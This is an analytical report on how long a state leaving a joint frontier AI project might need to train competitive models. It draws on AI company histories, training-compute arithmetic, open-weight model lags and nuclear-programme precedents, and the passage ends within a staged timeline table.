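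Companies publish little about their training methods. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), better architecture, optimisation and data selection let the company match its previous model's capability with less than a tenth of the computing. The post does not describe the changes. Meta also says that large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, is "notoriously prone to instability", but that its own version runs smoothly. A rival learns from this that more efficient and stable training is possible, but would have to hire someone from the team or repeat the work to find out how to do it.

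In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) sketches a frontier project for a coalition of mid-sized democracies, costing about $500 billion over four years. He would staff it with about seven founders, 150 senior researchers and a technical corps of 3,000. Leading laboratories employ several thousand people, but he thinks a new project could manage with fewer because it would have no large product business at first. He offers the figures as orders of magnitude. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, stresses that few people can advance the frontier at all. It argues that if a handful of them moved to a country outside the agreement, they would give that country's programme disproportionate capability.

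Suppose the joint project in the example has Leicht's 3,000 technical staff and 150 senior researchers, and a tenth of each group comes from the departing member. That is 300 technical staff and 15 senior researchers. If half of them go home, the state starts with 150 technical staff and seven or eight senior researchers, and has to find or train everyone else.

Half may be optimistic. Leicht expects senior researchers to cost $5–8 million a year each and estimates total staff costs at about $65 billion, partly because recruits would give up shares in their old companies. The remaining members and private laboratories could bid for the same people. Leicht also thinks researchers judge a project by how good its leaders are and how freely they can act. A programme that had just lost most of its partners and its chip supplier would have to convince them of both. Many researchers would also have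 reasons to stay where they work, such as families, houses and perhaps a second passport.

Some researchers may have joined because the project was international. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* argues that many prominent scientists dislike the closed, commercial way companies develop AI, and that a public multinational effort could attract them. Such researchers might well choose to stay if their own government left. According to the same article, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That number includes Canadians working in California as well as those in Toronto, so it is a poor guide to how many would return.

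The law could also discourage researchers from working for a departing state. MIRI's proposed agreement would bar citizens of member states from doing banned research anywhere in the world. It would also pay former AI developers to do safer work, which would make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire. A departing member's courts would presumably ignore the ban, but it would still matter to researchers who hoped to travel or work abroad again.

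A state can also recruit people who never worked in the project, as Britain and Pakistan drew on people trained abroad for their nuclear programmes. Leicht describes hiring from rival laboratories as a more or less legal form of industrial espionage. Researchers take working practices with them when they change jobs, so few secrets last long. He expects hiring to reveal less as laboratories divide their staff into sealed groups. A joint project could do the same, so that each person who went home would bring back only part of the method.

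### How long companies have taken

The best evidence on how long a team needs comes from companies that started from nothing or almost nothing. Their models can be compared on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of seven points is about six months.

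| Company | Start | First model near the frontier | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founded early 2021 | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | About 3 years |
| Mistral | Founded spring 2023 | Mistral Large 2, July 2024 | About 15 months |
| xAI | Founded March 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 28 months |
| Meta | Rebuilt its team from June 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 10 months |

Anthropic's founding is the closest thing to a precedent for an exit without weights. Its founders had years of experience at OpenAI, then the leading developer of language models, but left without its models or computers. They released their first public model after about two years and took roughly another year to match the best models available.

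Asplund's *xAI vs OpenAI vs Anthropic* describes a cluster of 100,000 chips at xAI, Elon Musk's company. The departing member in the example has the same number. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, though it labels the estimate speculative. At the 38 percent of nominal speed that Meta achieved with Llama 3, the example's 100,000 H100s would take five months to do a run of that size.

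Meta's ten months look the most encouraging for a departing state, but its situation was also the least like that state's. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI in June 2025 and hired its chief executive. Meta also offered some researchers packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, and it has committed hundreds of billions to data centres. It already had a large AI staff, although its previous model, Llama 4, was widely seen as a disappointment.

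When Muse Spark came out, it scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, against 157.7 for the strongest rival then available, a gap of a little over two months of progress. Kahn recalls that Meta had admitted using special versions of Llama 4 to raise its benchmark scores, so there was reason to doubt Muse Spark's first results. In later independent testing, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) put that version level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in September 2026, behind only models from Anthropic. The new team was then about fifteen months old.

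Staying near the frontier is a separate problem. Mistral, a French company, fell from about five months behind the frontier in July 2024 to almost eighteen months behind in February 2026. Developers can also regain ground quickly. Earlier in 2026, Leicht treated xAI and Meta as cautionary examples, noting that xAI had rented out computing power to Anthropic. By August, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), xAI's Grok 4.6, now published by Musk's SpaceX, scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

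All four were firms that could buy chips on the open market and hire from almost anywhere, which a state under sanctions could not do. They are also the ones that succeeded. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) describes famous researchers who raised billions for new companies and still struggled to compete, because frontier work also takes huge amounts of computing, access to data and years of losses. For a state with chips and some experienced staff but no weights, ten months is therefore close to the best case, and two to three years fits the record better.

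Leicht's own guess is similar. His coalition would produce a first, rudimentary model within months of switching on its first clusters, and could deploy a frontier model about two years after launch. But he assumes three million chips from a newer generation than the H100, at least thirty times what the departing member in the example has.

### How quickly methods lose their value

A secret method helps a departing member only until other developers have it or something equally good. One way to estimate that period is to measure how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match closed ones. Once an open-weight model matches a closed one, the closed model's developer no longer has an advantage from its private knowledge at that level of capability.

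Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, its analysts took the best open-weight model available, found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better, and counted the days in between. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

The test is generous to open models. Epoch's analysts resampled the benchmark data many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. If they require it to have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months. The average gap between the two frontiers was 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

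Other measurements vary with the date and the tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag on cyber skills. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months where the test questions are public, and eight to ten where they are private. A likely reason, according to Epoch's analysts, is that open developers tune their models harder to the public tests. The gap on private questions is probably the better guide for a state that wants a model to do real work.

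The methods a researcher carries home might keep their value for three to ten months. They could last longer if the joint project kept its models to itself. Open developers learn partly by training on the outputs of closed models (distillation), and Leicht points out that they cannot do this with a model they cannot access. The supply of good free models also depends on a few Chinese companies. The best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as Kimi.

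Algorithmic progress also keeps reducing the compute needed for a given capability, but estimates of its speed differ enormously. Epoch's list of models shows why. Each row below pairs a model with a later one that scored at least as high on the index with less training compute.

| Earlier model | Later model | Time between | Fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 21 months | 6 times |
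| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | DeepSeek-R1, updated (May 2025) | 3 months | 8 times |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 7 months | 86 times |

The first pair implies that the requirement falls nearly threefold each year. The last implies a fall of more than a thousandfold, which is not credible as a general rate. Epoch's figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and xAI seems to have used far more computing than it needed, since GPT-5 scored higher a month later with about an eighth as much. Kimi's developers may also have learned from the outputs of stronger models. A published rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends heavily on which leader and follower the analyst compares.

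The faster rates apply to a departing member at first, because it would be copying something that already works. They are a poor guide to how fast it could find new methods. MIRI's team, writing about countries outside a treaty, accepts that better algorithms could eventually cancel a coalition's advantage in chips, but thinks this would take a state with little computing power many years.

### Having the recipe but few experiments

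A state that knew an efficient training recipe could quickly reproduce the previous year's frontier models, even with far fewer chips than the project. If the departing member ran its 100,000 H100s at the 38 percent of nominal speed that Meta achieved, it could repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 in less than two days, on Epoch's estimate of the compute used. GPT-5 would take about three weeks, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would still take ten months.

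The final training run is only part of the cost, though. Leicht calls the low training costs often quoted for Chinese models "wildly misleading" because they leave out most of the computing a laboratory uses, including experiments, further training after the main run, and the AI agents that help its staff.

In the experiments described in Meta's post, the team trained a series of small models with the new recipe and fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates performance to the computing used in training. It then compared how many FLOP the new and old recipes needed to reach the same performance. Each small model takes little computing compared with the full run, but every serious change to the recipe needs its own series, and failed changes use chip time too.

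A returning researcher can remember which settings worked best, but if the state's chips, network or training data differ from the project's, some of those settings will no longer be right and the state will have to test again. With a tenth of the project's computing power, it can run about a tenth as many tests of the same size. When it first leaves, it can skip experiments the project has already done. A year later it will be choosing among new ideas, without project results to show which ones to skip.

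Meta's tenfold compute saving came about a year after Llama 4. If the project's methods were ten times as efficient as public ones, they would be worth as much to the departing member at the moment of exit as ten times as many chips. Ten times is probably the high end, because public methods also improved during that year. The advantage would shrink each month as open developers caught up.

### What a copy of the weights gives

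The departing member could use a copy of the weights immediately. In the mixed case, it could run the project's best model on the 40,000 chips at its smaller sites.

A state with its own copy of the weights could keep that service running as long as the chips worked, and nobody abroad could switch it off by refusing access. Leicht wrote his essay after the US government had used export controls to force a shutdown of Fable 5, Anthropic's leading model at the time, without much thought for the countries that relied on it.

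A state that left with a copy of the model weights could also train the model further. The most expensive stage of training would already be done, so adapting the model to a language, a weapons programme or new software tools would cost much less than starting again. The state could also use the model's answers to train a smaller, cheaper model, as open developers do with closed models.

The third benefit is help with research. Leicht thinks access to AI agents will be the hardest part of staffing a new project. Anthropic already limits the use of its strongest models for frontier development, and he thinks others may follow. He budgets $3 billion for foreign agents over the first eighteen months and warns that progress would be much slower without them. A departing member with the project's weights would not need to pay for foreign agents or get permission to use them.

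The weights do not include the training data, the training code, or any record of failed experiments, and there is no practical way to reconstruct the training procedure from the weights. A state with only the weights could run and adjust the model for years without learning how to make its successor.

The copied weights would also lose their value as open-weight models caught up. If those models stay three to ten months behind the frontier, then within a year of the exit anyone could download a model as good as the one the member took. The state would then keep only the benefit of what it had already done with its copy, so a member ready to use the model for research in the first weeks would gain far more than one that needed half a year to get its data centres running. If the project split the weights so that no member held a complete set, the state would have to start with a free model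 instead.

### When AI does part of the research

A state with few researchers might not need many if AI systems can do much of a laboratory's work. Leicht thinks they already do. He describes agents that write and run the code and report the findings, while people mostly supply ideas and attend meetings, and he predicts that agents will make up most of the workforce at frontier developers in 2027. If he is right, a state with the weights and chips could use them to replace the 3,000 engineers, but it would find it harder to replace the small group who decide what to try.

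There is some evidence that using AI for programming has had only a modest effect on overall progress so far. The best score on Epoch's index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, while developers handed a growing share of their programming to AI. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it rose by about 9 points in eight and a half months, or 13 points a year, which is no faster than the trend. This evidence isn't conclusive, because each further point may take more research than the last, and agents may have kept progress from slowing. But a large acceleration should have shown up by then, particularly as companies were also adding computing power.

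One reason the gain may be small is that experiments take chip time, which faster programming does not shorten. A simple model makes this clearer. Let one step of research in the project take *h* weeks of people's work and *c* weeks of computing. A departing member has a share *s* of the project's staff and a share *m* of its chips, and agents make people's work *k* times faster. Then

weeks per step = h / (s × k) + c / m

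For the project itself, *s* and *m* are both 1. Suppose *h* and *c* are one week each, the member has a tenth of the chips, and agents speed up the work tenfold. The table compares a member that has kept a full-sized staff with one that has the example's 150 returning engineers, a twentieth of the project's number.

| | Weeks per step without agents | Weeks per step with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 2 | 1.1 |
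| Member with a full staff | 11 | 10.1 |
| Member with a twentieth of the staff | 30 | 12 |

Automated research hardly speeds up the member with a full staff, because that member spends nearly all its time waiting for chips. It goes from 5.5 times slower than the project to about nine times slower. The member with few people becomes much faster than it was, and goes from fifteen times slower than the project to about eleven. Automated research can therefore narrow or widen a departing member's gap with the project, depending on whether the member was short of people or of chips.

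The numbers are invented and the model is crude. A team with a twentieth of the engineers would not take exactly twenty times as long, and a sensible team with few chips would choose smaller experiments. The agents also need chips, though the member could run them at the sites that cannot be used for training. The last column assumes that the member's agents are as good as the project's. That would be true on the day it left with a full copy of the weights, but less true each month afterwards unless it trained better agents itself.

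In both of the member's cases, a research step done with agents consists mostly of ten weeks of computing. Each badly chosen experiment therefore sets the state back ten weeks, a loss the project would make up in one. Seven or eight senior researchers who choose experiments well would matter more to the state's programme than the other 150 people who returned with them.

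## How long have states taken after leaving joint technical programmes?

AI companies are an imperfect guide to what a state under sanctions could do, and the closest precedents among states come from other fields. Five are documented well enough to compare. The stronger partner ended cooperation with Britain in 1946 and with China in 1960, while North Korea in 2003 and Britain after Brexit left by choice. Pakistan never belonged to the programme whose technology it used. One of its citizens stole the drawings and took them home.

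### Britain after the McMahon Act

During the Second World War, more than twenty British scientists worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In August 1946 the United States passed the McMahon Act, which prohibited Americans from sharing nuclear information. According to the UK Defence Journal, the act took effect on 1 January 1947 and ended all nuclear cooperation with other countries. Britain had wanted the partnership to continue.

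The British decided to copy the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, in which shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. They had left their written records at Los Alamos, so they wrote a manual from memory. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995; reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996) reports that the team could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but knew little about shaping plutonium, and that nobody knew how to make a crucible that would not react with molten plutonium. In 1944 planners had expected fewer than 400 staff to cover both reactors and weapons. By early 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon.

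Britain's timetable depended largely on how quickly it could produce plutonium. The official history by Gowing (1974), excerpted in *Canada's Plutonium Contribution to Britain's Nuclear Weapons Programme*, describes how the engineer Christopher Hinton had to design a plant to separate plutonium from reactor fuel using the results of experiments that a British team in Canada had done with 20 milligrams of it, about enough to cover a pinhead. The Canadian pilot plant meant to confirm the process was a year behind schedule. Hinton's plant at Windscale produced its first piece of plutonium metal on 31 March 1952, the deadline he had promised to meet.

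Canada kept helping throughout. The bomb team could not be sure that its chosen alloy would work until British researchers made their first plutonium metal from Canadian material in December 1951. The explosives shrank unevenly in their moulds, so workers filled the gaps with adhesive tape, and trials did not show that the flaws were small enough until the summer of 1952. More plutonium alone would probably not have brought the test forward by much.

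Britain tested its bomb on 3 October 1952, six years and two months after the Act was signed. But it had a head start, since ministers had authorised the plutonium reactor in December 1945, more than seven months before the Act, according to a British Academy chronology.

### China after the Soviet advisers left

The Soviet Union began helping China with nuclear research in the mid-1950s and with weapons in 1957. According to *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev promised China a model of an atomic bomb mainly to repay Mao Zedong's political support. He changed his mind after China shelled an island off Taiwan in 1958 without consulting him. In June 1959 Moscow told Beijing that it would not send the model for now, and by 23 August 1960 the last Soviet nuclear specialists had gone home, taking important blueprints with them.

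By the time the Soviet advisers left, some 260 Chinese had received training in nuclear engineering and design, and Soviet experts had helped choose sites and design plants for almost every stage of the work. Of 30 promised industrial projects, nine were complete. Another nine had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment, and Chinese engineers often had to restart unfinished projects from the beginning. The advisers had been allowed to lecture only on a design from 1951, and MacKenzie and Spinardi report that Chinese colleagues remembered the weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". But two of the designers left behind shredded but legible papers on implosion.

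The time China took seems to have depended mostly on making enriched uranium. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* calls this material China's first hurdle and reports that planners chose it over plutonium in April 1960, mainly because work on the plutonium site had made little progress. In their letter of June 1959, the Soviets had argued that withholding a model bomb would do no harm, since China needed at least two more years to make the material for a bomb.

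China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, just over four years after the last Soviet specialists left and a little over five after Moscow's letter refusing to supply a model bomb. China's leaders had planned for eight years. Shen and Xia conclude that the withdrawal slowed the programme but came far too late to stop it. A secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing later called the refusal a blunder, because it also lost Moscow its leverage.

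Mao intended from the start to use the peaceful aid as a foundation for weapons. A member that secretly prepared to leave a joint AI project would be doing much the same.

### Pakistan and the centrifuge drawings

In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, the joint British, West German and Dutch company that developed centrifuges. After India's nuclear test in 1974, he offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with stolen centrifuge blueprints, according to the Nuclear Museum, an American history site. A Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison, but he won on appeal.

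Khan set up his own laboratory in July 1976. Its engineers adapted a German centrifuge he had worked with at Urenco and first enriched uranium in April 1978, according to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005). That was only two years and four months after his return. The drawings and his experience must have helped a good deal, since Pakistan had little relevant industry. Pakistan made up for its lack of industry by buying parts abroad. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* describes a procurement network whose agents worked out of Pakistani embassies.

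Enriching enough uranium to weapon grade took much longer. *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Aftergood, 2009) quotes Khan, who claimed to have reached 90 percent enrichment by early 1983, seven years after his return, and to have had a weapon ready in December 1984, nine years after his return. Khan had a strong incentive to make his laboratory look good, and the separate Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission developed the country's first weapons. Pakistan did not test a bomb until 1998, so outsiders cannot use a test to confirm these dates.

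Going from a working centrifuge to a plant that makes bomb material seems to have taken about twice as long as building the first machines. American officials said that China had given Pakistan a proven bomb design, but that Pakistan's engineers still needed several years to master it.

### North Korea's exit

In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. States still dispute whether the notice was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006, three years and nine months after the announcement.

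North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is a set of rules rather than a joint programme, so no shared laboratory was involved. It had a reactor, a plant for separating plutonium, and about 8,000 used fuel rods that inspectors had been watching under a 1994 agreement. It expelled the inspectors just before announcing its withdrawal. By its own account it then separated the plutonium within months, which would leave about three years for building a bomb and choosing when to test it. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was due to engineering and how much to politics. The first test explosion was also weak, well under a kiloton, so it was at best a partial success.

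The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists North Korea among the customers of Khan's network, which sold centrifuge designs and whole enrichment plants. North Korea's 2006 bomb used plutonium, so those purchases probably did little to speed it up.

### Britain outside Galileo

Britain helped pay for Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, and British companies built parts of it. After Britain voted to leave the EU, the EU shut it out of work on Galileo's encrypted service for governments and armed forces, though Britain would have preferred to stay involved.

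In 2018 the UK government announced an 18-month programme to develop its own satellite system. The programme ended in September 2020 with outline plans but no satellites. The government then announced a new programme to look at cheaper and less conventional ideas (*Government to explore new ways of delivering 'sat nav' for the UK*, 2020). The new programme ran until November 2021 and produced ten technical concepts, which the UK Space Agency's *Space-based PNT Technical Concepts* summarises.

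Britain had engineers who could work on a national satellite navigation system. The UK government named Airbus, Inmarsat and Surrey Satellites among the companies it could call on, and cited an estimate that a long loss of satellite navigation would cost the economy £1 billion a day. But it looked at other options, giving value for money as the reason. British users could still receive the American GPS signal and Galileo's open service for free, which made a national system hard to justify even though Britain controlled neither. A state that leaves a joint AI project might likewise find it hard to justify building its own models when it can download others for free.

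### Why the drawings were not enough

Britain and Pakistan both had detailed information about a working nuclear weapon design and still took years to build their own. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute this to the need for tacit knowledge, which is skill that isn't written down. They studied the history of Los Alamos, interviewed nearly fifty current or retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, and compared the programmes of other countries. Frontier AI teams also depend on tacit knowledge.

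Most of the physics was known when the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943. A year earlier, its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, had thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years after the first plans, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the unexpected work was practical, such as making a gun that could fire two pieces of uranium together fast enough and still fit in a bomber.

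The Soviet programme is the clearest test of how much a design helps a state that has none of the people who produced it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the American bomb in 1945. They took four years to build a close copy, slightly longer than the Americans took to build the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, later said that the information had not greatly reduced the number of experiments his team had to do. It did let them pursue fewer approaches in parallel, and Hiroshima had already shown that a bomb was possible.

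Iraq had money, computers and foreign equipment, but no access to experienced designers. From the mid-1970s it bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies and collected most of the published knowledge. It still had no bomb in 1991. An Israeli air raid in 1981 had destroyed its probable source of plutonium, but MacKenzie and Spinardi also stress Iraq's lack of skilled staff. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists, among the things a nuclear programme needs, institutions that can manage a large construction project, which a state can't buy from a supplier either.

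There is some evidence on the other side. In the 1960s the American laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a design, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. But they only had to work on paper, and the practical problems in the other programmes mostly came after the design stage.

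Tacit knowledge also seems to matter less for the step from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. Britain, China and the Soviet Union all made that step faster than the United States had, and China did it in less than three years.

MacKenzie and Spinardi reject any conclusion of the form "it takes x months or years to design a nuclear weapon", for three reasons. Many of their interviewees opposed a ban on nuclear testing and so had a motive to insist that computer models could not replace experience, although those who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Almost every country also had to make its own bomb material while it worked on the design, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. The time also depended on money and urgency.

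### The cases compared

The times below run from the break to the first result. For Britain, the break is the passing of the Act in 1946, and for China it is the departure of the last specialists.

| Case | Kind of break | What the state took away | What it lacked | Time to a result | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1946 | Expulsion | Experience of its Los Alamos team and a manual written from memory | Plutonium and much practical technique | 6 years 2 months to a test | Plutonium, with the explosives close behind |
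| China, 1960 | Expulsion | Nine finished projects out of 30, and trained staff | The model bomb, some blueprints and key equipment | 4 years 2 months to a test | Enriched uranium |
| Pakistan, 1975 | Theft | Centrifuge drawings and one man's experience | Industry and parts | About 7 years to weapon-grade uranium, 9 to a weapon (Khan's claims) | Getting from first centrifuges to a working plant |
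| North Korea, 2003 | Exit | A reactor and fuel rods containing plutonium | A proven bomb design | 3 years 9 months to a weak test | Bomb engineering or politics |
| Britain and Galileo | Exit, followed by exclusion | Engineers and companies | Satellites and a case for the cost | None, with the plan dropped after about two years | Money |

The state that already had its material was quickest, and the one that had to build an enrichment industry from drawings was slowest. This fits the argument that the material matters most, but with five cases the pattern could easily be chance.

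### How far the comparison holds for AI

The four nuclear programmes in the table were trying to match a fixed capability, and their record looks worse when measured against a leader that kept advancing. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, the year of Britain's first atomic test, and Britain tested its own hydrogen bomb in 1957. Britain was therefore seven years behind on the atomic bomb and five on the hydrogen bomb. China was 19 years behind and then 15. The Soviet Union came closest, at four years and then about one. None of them would have met the standard of staying within six months of the leader.

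Gowing observes that the British, once they had started, could not stop at the outdated Nagasaki design. A state building AI would face much stronger pressure to keep going.

Several of these states had also started long before the break. China had worked on its programme for about five years, with Soviet help, and needed another four after 1960, or about nine in all. North Korea's reactor dated from the 1980s. These cases are still relevant to a state that leaves an AI project after years of cooperation, but China's four years are no guide for one that leaves in the first year, before its data centres are running and its people have learned the work.

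Failed attempts are a harder problem. MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology covers only successful programmes, and Iraq appears elsewhere in their study because inspectors dismantled its programme after a war. Libya bought from the same Khan network and gave up in 2003 without a bomb. Governments rarely publish the history of failed programmes, and a state that considered leaving but decided it could not manage alone leaves no record. Suppose ten states tried and five succeeded, after six years on average. A historian who found only the successes would report a breakout time of six years, even though half the states never broke out. The five cases here probably make leaving look easier than it is.

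British scientists had worked in many parts of Los Alamos, but none had seen everything, and they did not know some practical steps that nobody had thought to write down. A member of an AI project whose researchers had worked on only some parts of training would have similar gaps, and this is the finding that carries over best. China's case suggests that the timing of a cut-off matters as much as its severity, since withdrawing help after the partner has trained its people and built its plants mostly removes the help it needs least. Canada's help to Britain suggests that sanctions on a departing member would work poorly if even one capable partner kept supplying it.

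The number of years nuclear programmes took does not carry over to AI. They spent much of that time building plants to enrich uranium or make plutonium, and a departing member that kept 100,000 working chips would already have the equivalent. Its researchers could also test an idea on a small model in days, while a bomb designer had a handful of full tests in a career. Both differences would make an AI breakout faster. But a member that lost its chips might be worse off than Britain in 1946, because Britain could build a plutonium plant with its own engineers, while no likely member could make advanced AI chips alone.

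Bomb drawings are also a poor comparison for model weights, because a state with drawings still had to build the bomb, while a state with weights already has the trained model. The nuclear record is more relevant to how quickly that state could train the next model, because weights contain no more of the engineers' practical skill than Fuchs's diagram did. AI systems that can do much of the engineering might supply some of that skill by writing code and suggesting repairs, which Iraq's purchased machines could not do.

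## How many months would a competitive programme take?

Neither the nuclear programmes nor the AI companies show how many months a state would need if it kept a large cluster of chips but lost its partners. One way to estimate this is to list the work the state would have to do, judge how long each piece would take, and work out which pieces must wait for others. The estimate assumes that the member in the example, which has 100,000 H100-equivalents, announces its exit on the day it decides to leave and so has prepared nothing in secret. Most of the stage lengths below are guesses, but the length of the training run is simple arithmetic, and an economic model of how followers catch up with leaders gives a second estimate of the total.

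### The training run

The longest single step is usually the final training run, when the whole cluster works on one model. Its length depends on four numbers:

seconds = FLOP in the run / (chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of nominal speed)

In July 2026, a year after its release, Grok 4 was still the largest known training run on Epoch AI's list, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. 100,000 chips running at 40 percent of nominal speed, close to what Meta achieved with Llama 3, would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and finish a run of that size in 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or 145 days. With 50,000 chips it would take about 290 days.

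A cluster of this size would have been among the largest in the world not long ago. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading systems had passed 100,000 chips by April 2025.

Grok 4 is probably no longer the largest run, because developers often keep these figures secret. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A run on that trend would have used 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. The table gives the length of three runs, including one at the 10^27 FLOP of MacAskill's threshold, for the three cases of usable compute described earlier. (It rounds the best case up to 100,000 chips.)

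| Size of the run | 100,000 chips | 50,000 chips | 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 5 months | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10^27 FLOP (MacAskill's threshold) | 10 months | 19 months | 16 years |
| 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP (trend for July 2026) | 24 months | 4 years | 40 years |

A joint project with a million chips would probably train a model closer to the bottom row. With its chips running at 40 percent of nominal speed, it could finish a run the size of Grok 4's in two weeks and a run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 72 days. The departing member would need ten times as long for any run, so repeating the larger one with the same methods would take about two years.

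Training runs that were exceptionally large in 2025 are also becoming common. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch's analysts expect about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If a state spent most of 2027 on a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a run of that size would not stand out by the time it finished.

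With a fixed number of chips, delaying a long training run can make it finish sooner. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, roughly the rate between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. Each month of waiting then shortens the run by about 9 percent. For a 24-month run, the first month of waiting saves about two months of training, and waiting keeps helping until the run is down to about eleven months. The member would finish soonest by waiting eight or nine months and then training for eleven, ending in month 19 or 20 instead of month 24. Epoch AI has used a similar trade-off to estimate how long a training run can usefully last. Waiting only helps if new methods reach the member, however, and after an exit the remaining members would have strong reasons to withhold theirs.

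### Compute for experiments

Final training runs used 9.6 percent of research computing at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, also Chinese, according to Denain and Wu (2026) in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released.

They measured spending, and warn that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the same money buys fewer operations in experiments. Spending is the better measure for a calendar estimate, because an idle chip waiting for a failed job to restart still takes up time. If the departing member divided its chip time as MiniMax did, a final run of 145 days would imply about 640 days of research computing in total. With Z.ai's split, the total would be about 1,180 days, and with OpenAI's, about 1,510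 days, or just over four years.

These totals are too high for a state that already knows the recipe, because a company's research budget covers several models and some work that is useful only years later, or never. Denain and Wu expected companies that follow the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can learn from others what works. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's figure is also uncertain, because about 40 percent of its estimated training compute went to video models, and without them its share falls to about 12 percent. According to Anthropic, MiniMax had also extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, which would have saved it some experiments. A departing member with people from the project would know more than MiniMax could learn from outside.

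A member that holds the weights would need much less time, since it only has to train the existing model further. If this takes a tenth of the original run's compute, it would last about 15 days on 100,000 chips or 29 days on 50,000. Adding experiments at MiniMax's ratio brings the totals to 64 and 128 days, or roughly two and four months. The one-tenth figure is a guess, and a member that wanted a much better model than its copy would need more compute.

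### Which stages can overlap

The departing member would have to get control of its chips, rebuild the training software and data it could not take with it, and bring home or hire staff. It could do these three things at the same time. The later stages would have to happen in order, because the large experiments need working chips and software, the final training run needs the results of those experiments, and further training and testing need the model that run produces. The programme would therefore take as long as the slowest of the three preparatory tasks, plus the combined length of the later stages.

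The table applies this to a member without the weights that wants to train a model as good as the project's best on the day it left. The sums above give the figures for the three training runs, which use 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips, 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 50,000 chips, and 10^27 FLOP on 50,000 chips. The other figures are guesses.

| Stage | Well placed | Middle | Badly placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing the chips | 1 month | 3 | 6 |
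| Rebuilding software and data | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Moving and hiring staff | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| *Longest of these three* | *2* | *6* | *12* |
| Large experiments | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Final training run | 5 | 10 | 19 |
| Further training and testing | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | **10** | **23** | **43** |

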